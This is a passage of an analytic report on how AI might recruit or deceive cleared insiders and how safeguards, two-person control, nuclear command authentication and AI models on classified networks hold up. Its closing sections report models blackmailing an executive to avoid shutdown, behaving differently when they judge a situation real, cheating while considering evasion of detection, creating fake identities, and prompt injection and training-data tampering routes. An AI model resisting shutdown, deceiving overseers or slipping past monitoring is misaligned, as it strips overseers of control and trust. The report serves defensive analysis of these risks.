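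Mulligan also gives a reason why persuasive AI might be self-defeating. He imagines that Diane is unsure whether an attack will come tomorrow and receives a message about it. The message has two parts, one that depends on the truth and one that is pure persuasion, and she can't separate them. The better the sender is at tailoring messages to her, the less she can tell from finding this one convincing, so she should let it change her mind less. As tailoring spreads, everyone may have reason to put less trust in messages that aren't delivered in person.

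Suppose Diane initially puts the chance of an attack at 30 per cent. If a convincing message is three times as likely to reach her when an attack is coming as when it isn't, she should raise her estimate to about 56 per cent. If an AI can write an equally convincing message either way, the message is not evidence of an attack, and she should stay at 30 per cent.

A rational listener should behave that way, but there is little sign that people do. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants couldn't tell which partners were telling them falsehoods. The researchers also cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Cleared people might do better because their training gives them a specific reason to be suspicious, though Slater had that training too.

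Mulligan's argument also applies only to attempts to change what someone believes. A recruit whom the client has already paid doesn't need to judge whether the client was honest about the payment. Someone who enjoys a correspondent's affection may know that it could be false and carry on anyway.

### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

People who study AI takeover disagree about how much more persuasive than humans AI could become. If there is no practical limit, a sufficiently capable AI might talk almost anyone into almost anything. If the limit is close to the best human persuaders, AI would make manipulation cheaper and more common, but it couldn't get people to do anything a gifted con artist couldn't.

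Hackenburg and colleagues' results offer some support for a limit. When the AI had to write at human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Persuasion also rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each additional claim added less. Roughly tripling the number, from 12 to 37, added about 4 points. If the pattern held, another 4 points would take more than 100 claims in a quarter of an hour, which is more than most people can read. The AI's lead was also somewhat smaller among people who already knew a lot about the topic, at 5.4 points against 7.0 for those who knew less.

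Mulligan mentions another possible barrier, which is that people might always be able to recognise AI writing, come to resent it, and find a message less convincing for that reason. He rejects this argument because he doubts that people will always be able to recognise AI writing, and the volunteers who mistook an AI for a friend for a week support his view.

Those who expect no such limit reply that short arguments with strangers are a poor test. People change their lives for someone they love or have trusted for years, sometimes against their own judgement, and an AI could put unlimited time and attention into becoming that person. It could also earn trust by being right and useful repeatedly before misleading anyone. Sceptics answer that human advisers have always had such influence over powerful people, who still refuse them fairly often. No experiment has run long enough to settle this.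 The longest described here lasted a week, and the AI's advantage in it came from attentiveness, which reading speed doesn't limit.

For many purposes, whether AI persuasion is limited to the human level matters less than it seems. Slater's case suggests that the easiest targets don't require extraordinary persuasion. Such a limit would mainly protect people who would refuse any human recruiter. If an AI needs help from one of those people because nobody else has the right permissions, that limit could prevent it from succeeding.

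### From volunteers to cleared people

Participants in the experiments who changed their minds about a policy lost nothing, and those who gave away their whole bonus lost a pound, whereas Slater risked prison. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's persuasiveness may differ when the stakes are higher. A person can also fully agree with an argument and still be too frightened to act on it.

The participants had also agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them to stay in the conversation, but a cleared person can delete the first message. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that being persuasive doesn't give an AI access to anyone. Platforms may also demand more proof of identity as AI improves. But Yeo's job advertisements got clearance holders to make contact first.

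Training and monitoring make cleared people harder targets than students or survey participants. The university staff who received phishing emails are a partial test, since they had recent warnings and training materials, and one in ten still clicked on the AI's personalised emails. But clicking takes a second, while recruitment takes weeks, which gives the target time to have doubts or mention a new friend to a colleague, and gives the recruiter time to become important to the target. Human recruiters must ration their time, as the scam operations did by dropping unpromising targets early, while an AI could keep hundreds of slow conversations going in case one succeeded.

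A recruiter can tolerate a very high rate of failure. If one cleared person in a thousand would give something up, messaging 10,000 of them would produce about ten sources. Nobody knows the true rate, and any message could be reported. Still, because a recruiter depends on the most susceptible people, an average effect of a few points on an opinion scale is the wrong measure of this risk.

This reasoning holds only if the attacker can use any source. If the attacker needs one of 20 people with a particular permission, the same rate of one in a thousand gives about a 2 per cent chance that any of them would agree, and messaging anyone else wouldn't raise that chance.

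## What stops a recruited or deceived insider?

No safeguard reliably stops a cleared person from repeating a secret they already know. Safeguards can limit how much an insider takes, expose the activity sooner, and keep one person from doing the most dangerous things alone. The US government strengthened its safeguards after each major leak, but auditors have often found the work unfinished years later.

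They also change the odds for someone who approaches thousands of people, because some of those who refuse will report the approach.

### Limits on opening, copying and printing

Insiders can't send files they can't open, so enforcing need to know works against volunteers, recruits and deceived insiders, even if nobody notices anything wrong.

After Teixeira's arrest in April 2023, the Pentagon spent 45 days reviewing its security. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then told the department's components to act on the findings (Clark, 2023, *Austin directs DOD components to reinforce classified safeguards following security review*). His memo required them to appoint officers to control Top Secret material and to budget for equipment that detects electronic devices in secure rooms, according to Federal News Network. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, over the leak.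 It said it was improving enforcement of need to know for electronic and printed material, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

Administrators are harder to restrict, because they need powerful accounts to maintain a system. After Snowden's leaks, the NSA listed security improvements for its networks. The House Intelligence Committee found that four of them were still outstanding in August 2016, more than three years after the leaks. That month the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the NSA had more to do on its controls over privileged accounts. The CIA's inspector general found that the agency hadn't yet introduced multi-factor authentication for users of its main systems. Multi-factor authentication requires something besides a password, such as a physical token, which makes a colleague's password much less useful to an insider. The committee believed that Snowden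 had obtained several colleagues' passwords. These findings are ten years old, and the agencies may have finished the work since.

Limits on discs, drives and printers reduce how much a person can remove, which may be why Laatsch took so much less than Manning. The limits are probably more effective against someone bringing code in than against someone taking secrets out, because a person can memorise the date of an attack or write down a source's name but can hardly memorise a working program.

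Officials can only control the equipment they know about. In 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general examined 73 classified mobile devices at four military organisations and found incomplete records of them, according to Air Force Times' *Combatant commands mishandled classified mobile devices, audit finds* (2024). Those records should show each device's type and who has it.

### Monitoring what users do

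User activity monitoring records and analyses what each person does on a classified system. The software can flag a sudden bulk download or a technician looking at war plans, but it needs a baseline of normal activity to compare against.

After Manning's disclosures, President Obama ordered agencies to set up programmes against insider threats. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined six parts of the Defense Department. GAO reported in *Insider Threats* (2015) that all six had begun to apply the minimum standards, but only three had worked out a baseline of normal activity. Four years after Snowden's leaks, the inspector general still considered the department's efforts insufficient, according to Federal Times' *Pentagon watchdog*. The department issued a fuller plan in 2019, and GAO closed its recommendations.

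The Teixeira leak led to further changes. Defense One (2023) reported that the Pentagon planned a new office to oversee monitoring across the department. An official said the immediate aim was to make sure people used the monitoring tools appropriately, which suggests the department had tools it wasn't using well.

The Energy Department, which builds and maintains the country's nuclear weapons, was slower. It started its insider threat programme in 2014, and in 2017 it recorded about 250 insider security incidents, of which it considered 100 serious and several malicious, according to NY1's *Watchdog urges Energy Dept. to improve nuclear security protections* (2023). GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) found that the department still hadn't carried out seven required measures, although independent reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations. Two offices shared responsibility for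 the programme, and one reported separately to the energy secretary. GAO was also concerned about how the department monitored users on its classified networks, according to Defense One.

The department reorganised the programme in December 2024. By spring 2026 GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations, leaving two partly addressed. The department still had to finish a system for tracking what reviewers told it to fix, and to show that the programme had enough money and staff.

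Some insiders would be hard to detect even with complete monitoring. Snowden's copying looked like his ordinary work, and Slater leaked what he remembered. An insider who changes a file or a setting leaves a trace on the monitored system, but if the damage is immediate, the trace may only help investigators identify the person afterward.

People can also learn to ignore alerts when there are too many. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by the nuclear security specialists Bunn and Sagan, describes a 2012 break-in at Y-12, a Tennessee plant that stores weapons-grade uranium. An 82-year-old nun and two other protesters crossed four fences and reached the wall of the storage building. They set off several detectors, but a new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras for checking alarms had been broken for months, and the guards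 had apparently tired of investigating.

Tests may not reveal such weaknesses. Years before the break-in, the security contractor at Y-12 was telling its guards in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. Its guard force received "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses.

Officials can also hold sensitive conversations on private phones, which monitoring a classified network can't detect. In March 2025 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a review of the defense secretary's reported use of Signal, a commercial messaging app, for official business, including possible discussion of classified information. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) examined the department's rules on such apps, and a separate report covered the facts of the case.

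### Vetting after the clearance

For most of the clearance system's history, investigators checked people before granting access and again after some years. Continuous vetting adds automated record checks for as long as a person holds a clearance. The council that runs the reform says all national security personnel are now enrolled, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce*.

Agencies have to review the alerts that these checks produce. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reports that alerts needing review passed 100,000 in a single quarter of fiscal 2025, up from about 30,000 a quarter two years earlier. The Defense Department has been developing a new computer system for vetting since 2016. It expected to finish in 2019 but now aims for 2027, and the wider reform has slipped from 2026 to 2028. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted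 continuous vetting.

Vetting has also created a risk. Czyz recalls that in 2015 hackers broke into the government's personnel systems and compromised vetting files on more than 22 million people. Whoever has those files has a list of people with access and personal details that a recruiter could use.

Bunn and Sagan give two reasons not to rely on background checks. The first is that the checks miss some threats. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. The second is that people change after they are hired. In 1992 a trusted longtime employee stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant.

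Continuous vetting may reveal a warning sign in a recruited insider, such as growing debt. It is much less likely to identify a deceived insider, who may have no debts or grievances and may not know that anything is wrong.

### Reporting a suspicious contact

A target who reports an approach can expose a recruiter before any harm occurs. Where the report goes depends on whom the target works for. A contractor's security staff pass reports to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees more than 12,500 cleared sites in industry. Each Defense Department component must send reports about its own risky insiders to a central office, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General. A retired official looking for consulting work may not know whom to tell.

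Foreign entities tried to get classified information and technology from industry thousands of times in 2023, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). DCSA had 479 people working on industrial security in 2025. Auditors found that it lacked analytical tools that would help field staff assess regional risks and let the agency identify the most significant trends. It was also replacing its main database but hadn't consistently involved future users in the work. These problems affect whether anyone notices that the same stranger has written to employees at ten companies.

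There is no public estimate of how many approaches go unreported, but the evidence on whether people report colleagues is discouraging. Members of Teixeira's unit chose not to tell security officials what they had seen. Bunn and Sagan cite a study in which 97 per cent of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure had worried supervisors or co-workers beforehand. Reporting a stranger should be easier than reporting a friend, unless the target has already said something they shouldn't have or has become fond of the stranger.

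Even when people do report, offices may fail to combine what they know. Before Major Nidal Hasan shot dead thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009, an FBI-led task force in San Diego had found his emails to a foreign terrorist. Another task force, in Washington, was responsible for him. Neither watched his later messages, because each thought the other was doing it.

GAO reviewed ten parts of the Defense Department and found that nine didn't consistently train staff about the risks of publicly available online information about them. Eight hadn't assessed threats in all the required areas, which include insider threats. Warnings also do harm if they make people suspicious of every recruiter. Kyzer (2026) argues in *The next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring* that agencies must recognise the danger without making it harder to hire the people they need.

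### How much reporting matters

A simple calculation shows how reporting limits a large campaign. Suppose a recruiter contacts one person at a time, and each approach has a 0.1 per cent chance of success (p) and a 5 per cent chance that the target reports it (q), and otherwise has no result. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured either one among cleared people.

Approaches that have no result change nothing, so only successes and reports matter. Successes make up p/(p + q) of these, or 0.1 out of 5.1, about 2 per cent. If the first report ends the campaign, this is the chance of recruiting anyone at all. The campaign would last about 20 approaches on average.

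Suppose it takes k reports to end the campaign, perhaps because each goes to a different office. The recruiter then fails only if all k reports come before the first success, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (q/(p + q))^k. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for people half as likely to give in.

| Reports needed to end the campaign | Chance of success at p = 0.1% | Chance of success at p = 0.05% |
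|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 9% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 50 | 63% | 39% |
| 100 | 86% | 63% |

If it takes 50 reports to end the campaign, training that made people twice as hard to recruit would cut the recruiter's chance of success from 63 to 39 per cent. Acting on the first report would cut it to 2 per cent without making anyone harder to recruit. Linking reports together therefore matters more than any one refusal, because reporting a message, unlike just deleting it, can protect everyone the recruiter hasn't yet contacted.

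The calculation is too optimistic in assuming that an AI would contact people one at a time. If it sent 1,000 messages before anyone could act on a report, its chance of at least one success would be about 63 per cent. But about 50 people would also report the messages. Recruitment usually takes weeks, so investigators who connected those reports might still have time to find the person who had replied and limit what the recruiter got from them.

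Ending a campaign is also harder than closing an account, because the operator can return under another name. Investigators would have to link the new accounts to the old ones, as researchers did with the fake consulting firms' websites.

Reporting protects small groups less, because the attacker may run out of targets before anyone reports the approach. If only 20 people have the permission an attacker needs, ending the campaign at the first report cuts the chance of success only from about 2 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. Governments therefore protect the most dangerous permissions by requiring more than one person to use them.

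### Two-person control

Under two-person control, nobody may perform a critical act alone or be alone with a critical item. A second authorised person must be present and must understand the task well enough to notice a wrong step. The US Air Force calls this the two-person concept and has issued a formal instruction on it, which is in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, a collection of papers on nuclear command.

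The two-person rule does little to protect information, since neither person can monitor what the other remembers. It is much better at controlling actions inside a system. Suppose any one person has a 0.1 per cent chance of giving in. If two people decide independently, the chance that both give in is one in a million. If the second gives in 10 per cent of the time when the first does, the chance is one in ten thousand.

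The difference matters if an attacker can try many pairs. Across 1,000 pairs, the chance of finding one that cooperated would be about 0.1 per cent if people decided independently, and nearly 10 per cent if the second person sometimes followed the first. All these inputs are illustrative.

The two people in a real pair aren't independent of each other. They work the same shifts, share the same complaints and trust each other, and one may outrank the other. Bunn and Sagan report that groups of insiders committed about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database of thefts and attacks at guarded sites. That share is far too high to treat conspiracies as freak events, though it doesn't measure the chance that a second person follows the first. Yet nuclear security experts seem to treat them that way. In a survey covering most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, none of the experts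 rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

In 1984 two bodyguards of India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, conspired to kill her. In 1998 a group at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb.

Someone can also coerce both people at once. The Northern Bank in Belfast had a vault that only two managers together could open. In 2004 thieves dressed as policemen came to the managers' homes, took their families hostage and forced the managers to help steal £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. A stranger sending messages couldn't use this kind of coercion without people on the spot.

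Deception can get past a two-person rule without coercing anyone. Suppose both members of a pair receive a message that appears to come from headquarters and tells them to change a setting, and each sees the other accept it. If such a message would convince a pair as often as it would convince one person, the chance of success goes back up to 0.1 per cent. The second person is a check on a disloyal or careless colleague but offers little protection against a falsehood they both believe, so the pair also needs a way to test whether the message is genuine.

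### Nuclear command and control

American nuclear command and control combines two-person control with such a test. Officials design it for two competing purposes. According to the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for Congress, the system must let the president authorise the use of nuclear weapons in a crisis and also prevent unauthorised or accidental use.

Only the US president can authorise the use of the country's nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the president may consult military advisers, who must then transmit and carry out the order. General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, said his job was to give advice and the president had the authority to order a launch. Slater's post at Strategic Command gave him no such authority, and neither did Manning's or Teixeira's access to intelligence.

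People who receive an order check its authentication code against secret material they already hold, which shows whether the sender was entitled to give it. Code locks on nuclear weapons add a further barrier. After President Kennedy called for tighter control in the 1960s, officials proposed putting these locks on all nuclear bombs. Later doctrine required the president to be able to release some groups of weapons without releasing the rest, which led mathematicians to develop one-time authentication codes. Banks once used secret keys in a similar way to confirm money transfers by telegraph.

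Codes are a particularly good defence against a persuasive AI. The crew checks whether the code matches, and doesn't have to judge whether the sender sounds honest or the reasons make sense. An AI could still try to get the codes from people with access, but it would face vetting, restricted access and two-person control.

The forces are also spread out, in submarines, bombers and underground silos. The command network has an estimated 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and the Defense Department is replacing many of them. The network has to work at all times, including during and after an attack, according to another Congressional Research Service briefing.

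These protections make some kinds of interference harder than others. An attacker might want to cause a launch, prevent one, or mislead the people who decide whether to launch.

### Causing a launch

To cause a launch without the president, an attacker would need an order that passes authentication and a crew that carries it out. Deceiving or corrupting one officer wouldn't be enough, and a false message that deceived both members of a crew would still need a valid code. The one-in-a-million figure for a pair shows why requiring separate people to cooperate is so effective when their failures are independent, though it isn't an estimate of the real risk.

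Two-person control governs the people who handle weapons and carry out orders, but the president can decide to launch without anyone else's agreement. Anyone who could persuade the president that an attack was under way, or that a launch was necessary, wouldn't need to steal a code. But the president is one of the most closely guarded people in the world, and has advisers who would probably have access to other sources of information. Influencing the president's decision would therefore mean deceiving a government, and messages to a lonely official would be a small part of that.

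### Preventing a launch

Two-person control can make it easier for an attacker to stop a launch, because both members of a crew have to cooperate and one who refuses may be enough to block that crew. If the attacker has a 0.1 per cent chance of corrupting each person independently, the chance of corrupting at least one of the two is about 0.2 per cent, roughly 2,000 times the chance of corrupting both.

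Stopping one crew would leave the others able to act. If an attacker had to stop three crews and each decided independently, the chance of stopping all three would be about eight in a billion. The real number of crews is larger, and commanders can send orders by more than one route. A single fault in a system that many crews share would be more dangerous than a series of individual recruits. Finding and exploiting such a fault would probably require technical knowledge as well as an insider.

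Insiders have sabotaged safety equipment and nuclear plants, according to Bunn and Sagan. In 2012 investigators found signs that someone had tampered with a backup generator at the San Onofre power plant in California, so that the generator would have failed if the plant had needed it. In 1982 an insider working with the African National Congress set off explosives at a South African nuclear plant that hadn't yet started operating. In Lithuania, an employee allegedly put a virus into a nuclear plant's control system, hoping to be rewarded for exposing its poor security. These cases involved power plants, which have different safeguards from nuclear forces, but they are evidence that insiders will damage systems as well as leak from them.

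It is unclear how reliably American nuclear communications would survive such interference. In January 2019 Hyten said he was confident that the system worked but didn't understand why or how, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. The institute argues that the official testing methods may overstate how reliable the system would be in wartime, though its concern is war damage and complicated technology, not corrupted crews. Still, if the system's own commander can't fully explain it, both its defenders and an attacker could miss a hidden weakness.

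### Misleading commanders

An attacker could try to mislead commanders without having a launch code or a cooperative crew. The attacker might try to convince them that an attack is coming, that a real warning is false, or that another country's intentions are different from what they really are. Authentication can confirm who sent an order, but not whether the person who gave it understood the situation.

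When warning systems detect a possible attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary and other senior advisers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). Analysts cited by the service estimate that the president could have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Some analysts outside government question whether the United States should keep the option of launching so quickly, because the time pressure could lead to a mistaken launch. Officials would also have little time to investigate a suspicious report.

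Warning of a missile attack comes from radars and satellites, so a convincing message to one adviser wouldn't make a missile appear on a screen. An attacker would have to interfere with the sensors or the computers that process their data, or influence how people interpret an ambiguous signal. An attacker has more opportunity to deceive leaders during a slower crisis, when they rely on intelligence reports, news and conversations with other governments. CSIS, a Washington research institute, lists disinformation among the future challenges to nuclear command and control.

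Giving a commander false information also gives the attacker less control than sending a crew a false order with a valid code, because the commander still decides how to respond. An attacker who wanted to keep American forces from acting might put them on alert instead.

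## What changes when AI systems are installed on classified networks?

The owners of a classified network install AI systems on it themselves, so these systems don't need an insider to bring them across the air gap. Commercial models now run on American classified systems, where they help military analysts find targets and summarise intelligence. An AI outside the network would still need somebody with access, whereas these models already have some access and cleared people consult them as part of their work.

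### Which models are installed, and for what

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was the first developer of advanced AI to install its tools in agencies that do classified work, according to La Nación's *Es oficial*, an Argentine account of BBC reporting. In February 2026 the Defense Department was pressing AI companies to offer their models at every level of classification with fewer restrictions on users, according to a Reuters report relayed in Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being able to use the models for "all lawful purposes" and, when talks failed, designated the company a supply chain risk.

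On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight other companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Its announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, covers networks at Impact Level 6 and the higher Impact Level 7. Level 6 handles information up to Secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The announcement describes the work broadly, as combining data, helping forces understand a situation and supporting their decisions, and names no models or starting dates.

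An agreement to install a model doesn't show that it is running. The clearest public evidence of use comes from the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the data company Palantir that the Pentagon uses to organise intelligence. Analysts call up satellite images and drone footage in Maven and pass them to language models, which help identify targets and draft summaries that go up the chain of command, according to Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, a Brazilian account of the same BBC reporting. In September Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and had found xAI's Grok faster than both. Michael said the move away from Anthropic on classified systems was about 90 per cent complete, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic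 by October* (Vincent, 2026).

Removing Claude took months. Michael said that Maven had switched long before September, but former officials and contractors told the BBC that the military was still using Claude late that month, including in operations against Iran. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September and that the department then said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the BBC that models are hard to remove once they are part of a larger system. An agency that stopped trusting a model might have to keep using it while engineers rebuilt the software around it, even though it could cancel a suspected spy's login the same day.

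Intelligence agencies have similar plans. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026), an article in the national security publication Lawfare, quotes the CIA's deputy director as saying in April that AI co-workers would "help draft key judgments" within a couple of years.

The largest usage figures come from GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, so they don't show how many agents work on classified networks. The May announcement credits the platform with over 1.3 million users and hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT joined it on 31 August after months of security testing. Yet one official complained to Vincent in September that they couldn't build agents on the platform or connect it to their inbox. The department may be counting much simpler tools as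 agents than this official had in mind.

### How a model gets in

A trained model consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that determines how it responds to what it receives. Installing the model means copying those numbers. Suppliers and methods vary with the security level, but a copy has to go through roughly these steps:

1. The developer trains the model on its own computers and supplies the weights, along with the software that runs them.
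2. Security staff scan the files for malicious code and test how the model behaves.
3. Authorised staff move the files onto the network, on removable media or through a cross-domain device.
4. Administrators load the model onto servers inside, decide who may use it, and connect it to databases and other programs.
5. When the developer releases a new version, the agency repeats the process.

Ordinary software takes the same route. Maintaining that software can also cause problems, as it reportedly did in November 2026, when the NSA's classified internal network suffered outages (Matishak, 2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*).

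A scan of a model's files can confirm that nobody has altered them since they left the developer, and it can find known malware, but it can't show what the model will do, because nobody can read that directly from the weights. Testers have to run the model and observe its behavior, and they can try only a small share of the situations it will be used in. A network's defenders try to keep out the payload of a conventional attack, but they install an AI model deliberately, along with any harmful tendencies it has.

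### What it can read, change and send

An installed model doesn't automatically have access to everything on the network. In a common setup called retrieval-augmented generation, software finds documents relevant to a user's question and supplies them to the model with the question. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the model doesn't permanently retain the documents. In The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*, Brian Raymond, head of the data company Unstructured, says that analysts can retrieve only what their jobs allow. If the permissions work, the model receives only documents that the user could have opened.

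An AI model with tools, meaning permission to run programs, edit files or send messages, can act directly inside a system, whereas a model that only writes text can affect the world only through its readers. On 1 December 2026 Salesforce launched a platform that it says lets agencies build agents for "mission-critical work" in classified and air-gapped settings. Help Net Security's *Salesforce lets agencies train AI models within their own security boundaries* (2026) reports the company's claim that built-in permissions control "who and what" may view or act on each piece of information. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and they don't show that any agency has given an agent such permissions on a classified network.

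The air gap still separates the model from copies of itself outside, so the model normally can't send them what it reads or receive their instructions. Identical copies might react to the same event in the same way without communicating, but the copy inside would have to guess what the others were doing and when.

Text from outside still reaches classified networks. Analysts study foreign news, intercepted messages and captured files, and an outsider could hide instructions to the model in any of them, a technique called prompt injection. Mythos 5 tried something related in AISI's hacking challenge, using files aimed at people's AI coding assistants. On an isolated network, the outsider would get no reply to show whether the instructions had worked. But they would not need a cleared accomplice, because an analyst could give the model the text in the course of ordinary work.

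Models may soon influence how documents are marked as well. On 5 October 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered a pilot of AI tools to help classify and declassify material. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, describes the pilot as a response to outdated procedures. A limited version is due within 180 days. If it works, it will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. The case for automation is strong because the current process has high error rates and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. But guards and filters rely on markings, so if a tool marked a secret document too low and no official caught the error, the document could leave through an approved channel.

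### Training on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a model would be trained in an accredited data centre on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with clearances. Officials wanted to try the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

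Training a model on classified documents would weaken the permission checks that are possible with retrieval. With retrieval, software can check a user's permissions before it supplies a document. A model trained on the document may retain parts of it in its weights and might repeat them to someone with no need to know. An agency could keep a separate model for each group of people with the same access, but this would cost more and leave each model with less training data.

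Training also gives someone inside the network a new way to interfere. By changing the training data, they might change the model's answers to everyone who used it later, a much wider effect than altering one report. They would need access to the data and some understanding of training, and testing might expose the change.

The May agreements describe deploying AI and don't mention training it on classified data. Salesforce was advertising training inside classified environments by December.

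### Anthropic's simulated companies

The best-known evidence that a model might misuse its access comes from an experiment Anthropic published in June 2025. Researchers gave Claude control of a fictional company's email account. Claude learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic then put 16 models from several developers into similar situations. Most showed some tendency to blackmail, as Graves recounts, and some leaked confidential information in other set-ups. In Anthropic's published results, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs of the main test, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent.

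Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived. The researchers put the threat and the compromising secret in the same inbox and left the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown. An employee in a real office could appeal to a colleague or wait for more information. Anthropic acknowledged these limitations and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. The rates therefore don't predict how often a deployed model would act against the organisation using it.

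When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real and in under 7 per cent of those in which it concluded it was a test. That difference is hard to explain if the model was only playing along with what it recognised as fiction. Anthropic did later attribute the behaviour to stories Claude had absorbed about machines resisting shutdown.

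These models are old, and newer ones do better on this test. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, and that teaching models the reasons for good behaviour had worked much better than giving them examples of it. So developers can train out a fault they know about, but this is less reassuring about faults they haven't found. Mythos 5, which created fake identities in AISI's challenge, is newer than any of the 16 models.

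An isolated network would also remove some of the options models had in the simulated companies. A model on such a network couldn't email documents to a rival firm, but it could still slant a summary or, if it had access to internal email, threaten someone.

### Is an AI system an insider?

Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college, argues that agencies should treat AI systems as a counterintelligence problem. Counterintelligence officers deal with people who have legitimate access, who may use it in unauthorised ways, and whose thinking is hard to discern. A model with access to secrets, some discretion and influence over what analysts believe is in a similar position, whether or not it has anything like a motive. Her argument doesn't cover ordinary wrong answers or software vulnerabilities, which other specialists already handle.

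Graves worries most about distortion. A model that prepares a morning briefing chooses which reports to include before the analyst has read any of them. Graves compares this to Kim Philby, the Soviet spy who ran the anti-Soviet section of Britain's MI6 and so helped shape what the agency believed about Moscow. She also cites Israel's failure to anticipate the October 1973 attack. Israeli intelligence had plenty of warnings, but it assumed that Egypt wouldn't attack without air superiority and gave too little weight to evidence to the contrary.

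She proposes officers who would record which data each model used and which reports it influenced, and periodically recheck the models, as agencies do with cleared staff. If a model proved unreliable, the officers would reopen the judgements it had influenced, since a developer's fix to the model would not withdraw intelligence estimates already issued.

One reply is that the government already has people for this. The NSA has an AI security centre, and the Pentagon's AI office tests systems. That office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Graves answers that these bodies check whether a system performs as specified or has been hacked, not whether it still deserves trust. The disagreement is partly about which office should do the work.

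A larger weakness in the comparison with spies is that a model on an isolated network has no contact with an outside handler. Philby was so damaging because Moscow received what he learned and told him what it wanted. Without such contact, espionage by a model is unlikely unless a human helps, but the worry about distortion remains because distortion requires no contact with anyone.

Models are also easier to inspect than people. An agency can pause a model, copy it and run thousands of tests on it. Anthropic has developed a technique that partly translates a model's internal activity into words. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on one training task, the translation suggested that it was considering how to avoid detection, which its visible answer didn't reveal. The technique also suggested that models recognise tests more often than their written output shows, so good test results may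 not carry over to real work.

A model might well make fewer mistakes than human analysts, who also leave things out and have fixed ideas. But analysts differ, so one may notice what another has missed. If they all use the same model, they may all miss the same report.

### The human steps that remain

For an outsider, the hardest part of attacking an air-gapped network is getting anything onto it. Installing an AI system there removes that step. It also removes the need for a stranger to approach the target, who might report the contact. Users start conversations with the installed model themselves, and their employer permits them to rely on its answers. The experiments in which AI out-persuaded debaters used strangers, so they don't measure how much a trusted tool would influence people who consult it every day.

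An AI outside a classified network gains from a model installed inside only if that model serves its purposes. That could happen if both are copies of a model with a harmful tendency, if hidden instructions reach the model inside, or if someone has tampered with its training. Otherwise, the AI outside still needs a person with access.

Taking information out of a classified network still requires a person or an approved transfer. If the model can only advise, a person must also carry out any action inside the network. Administrators decide, through the permissions they give a model, whether it can change a record or send an order. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or for "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).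 Such a term keeps a person in the decision only as long as the customer honours it.

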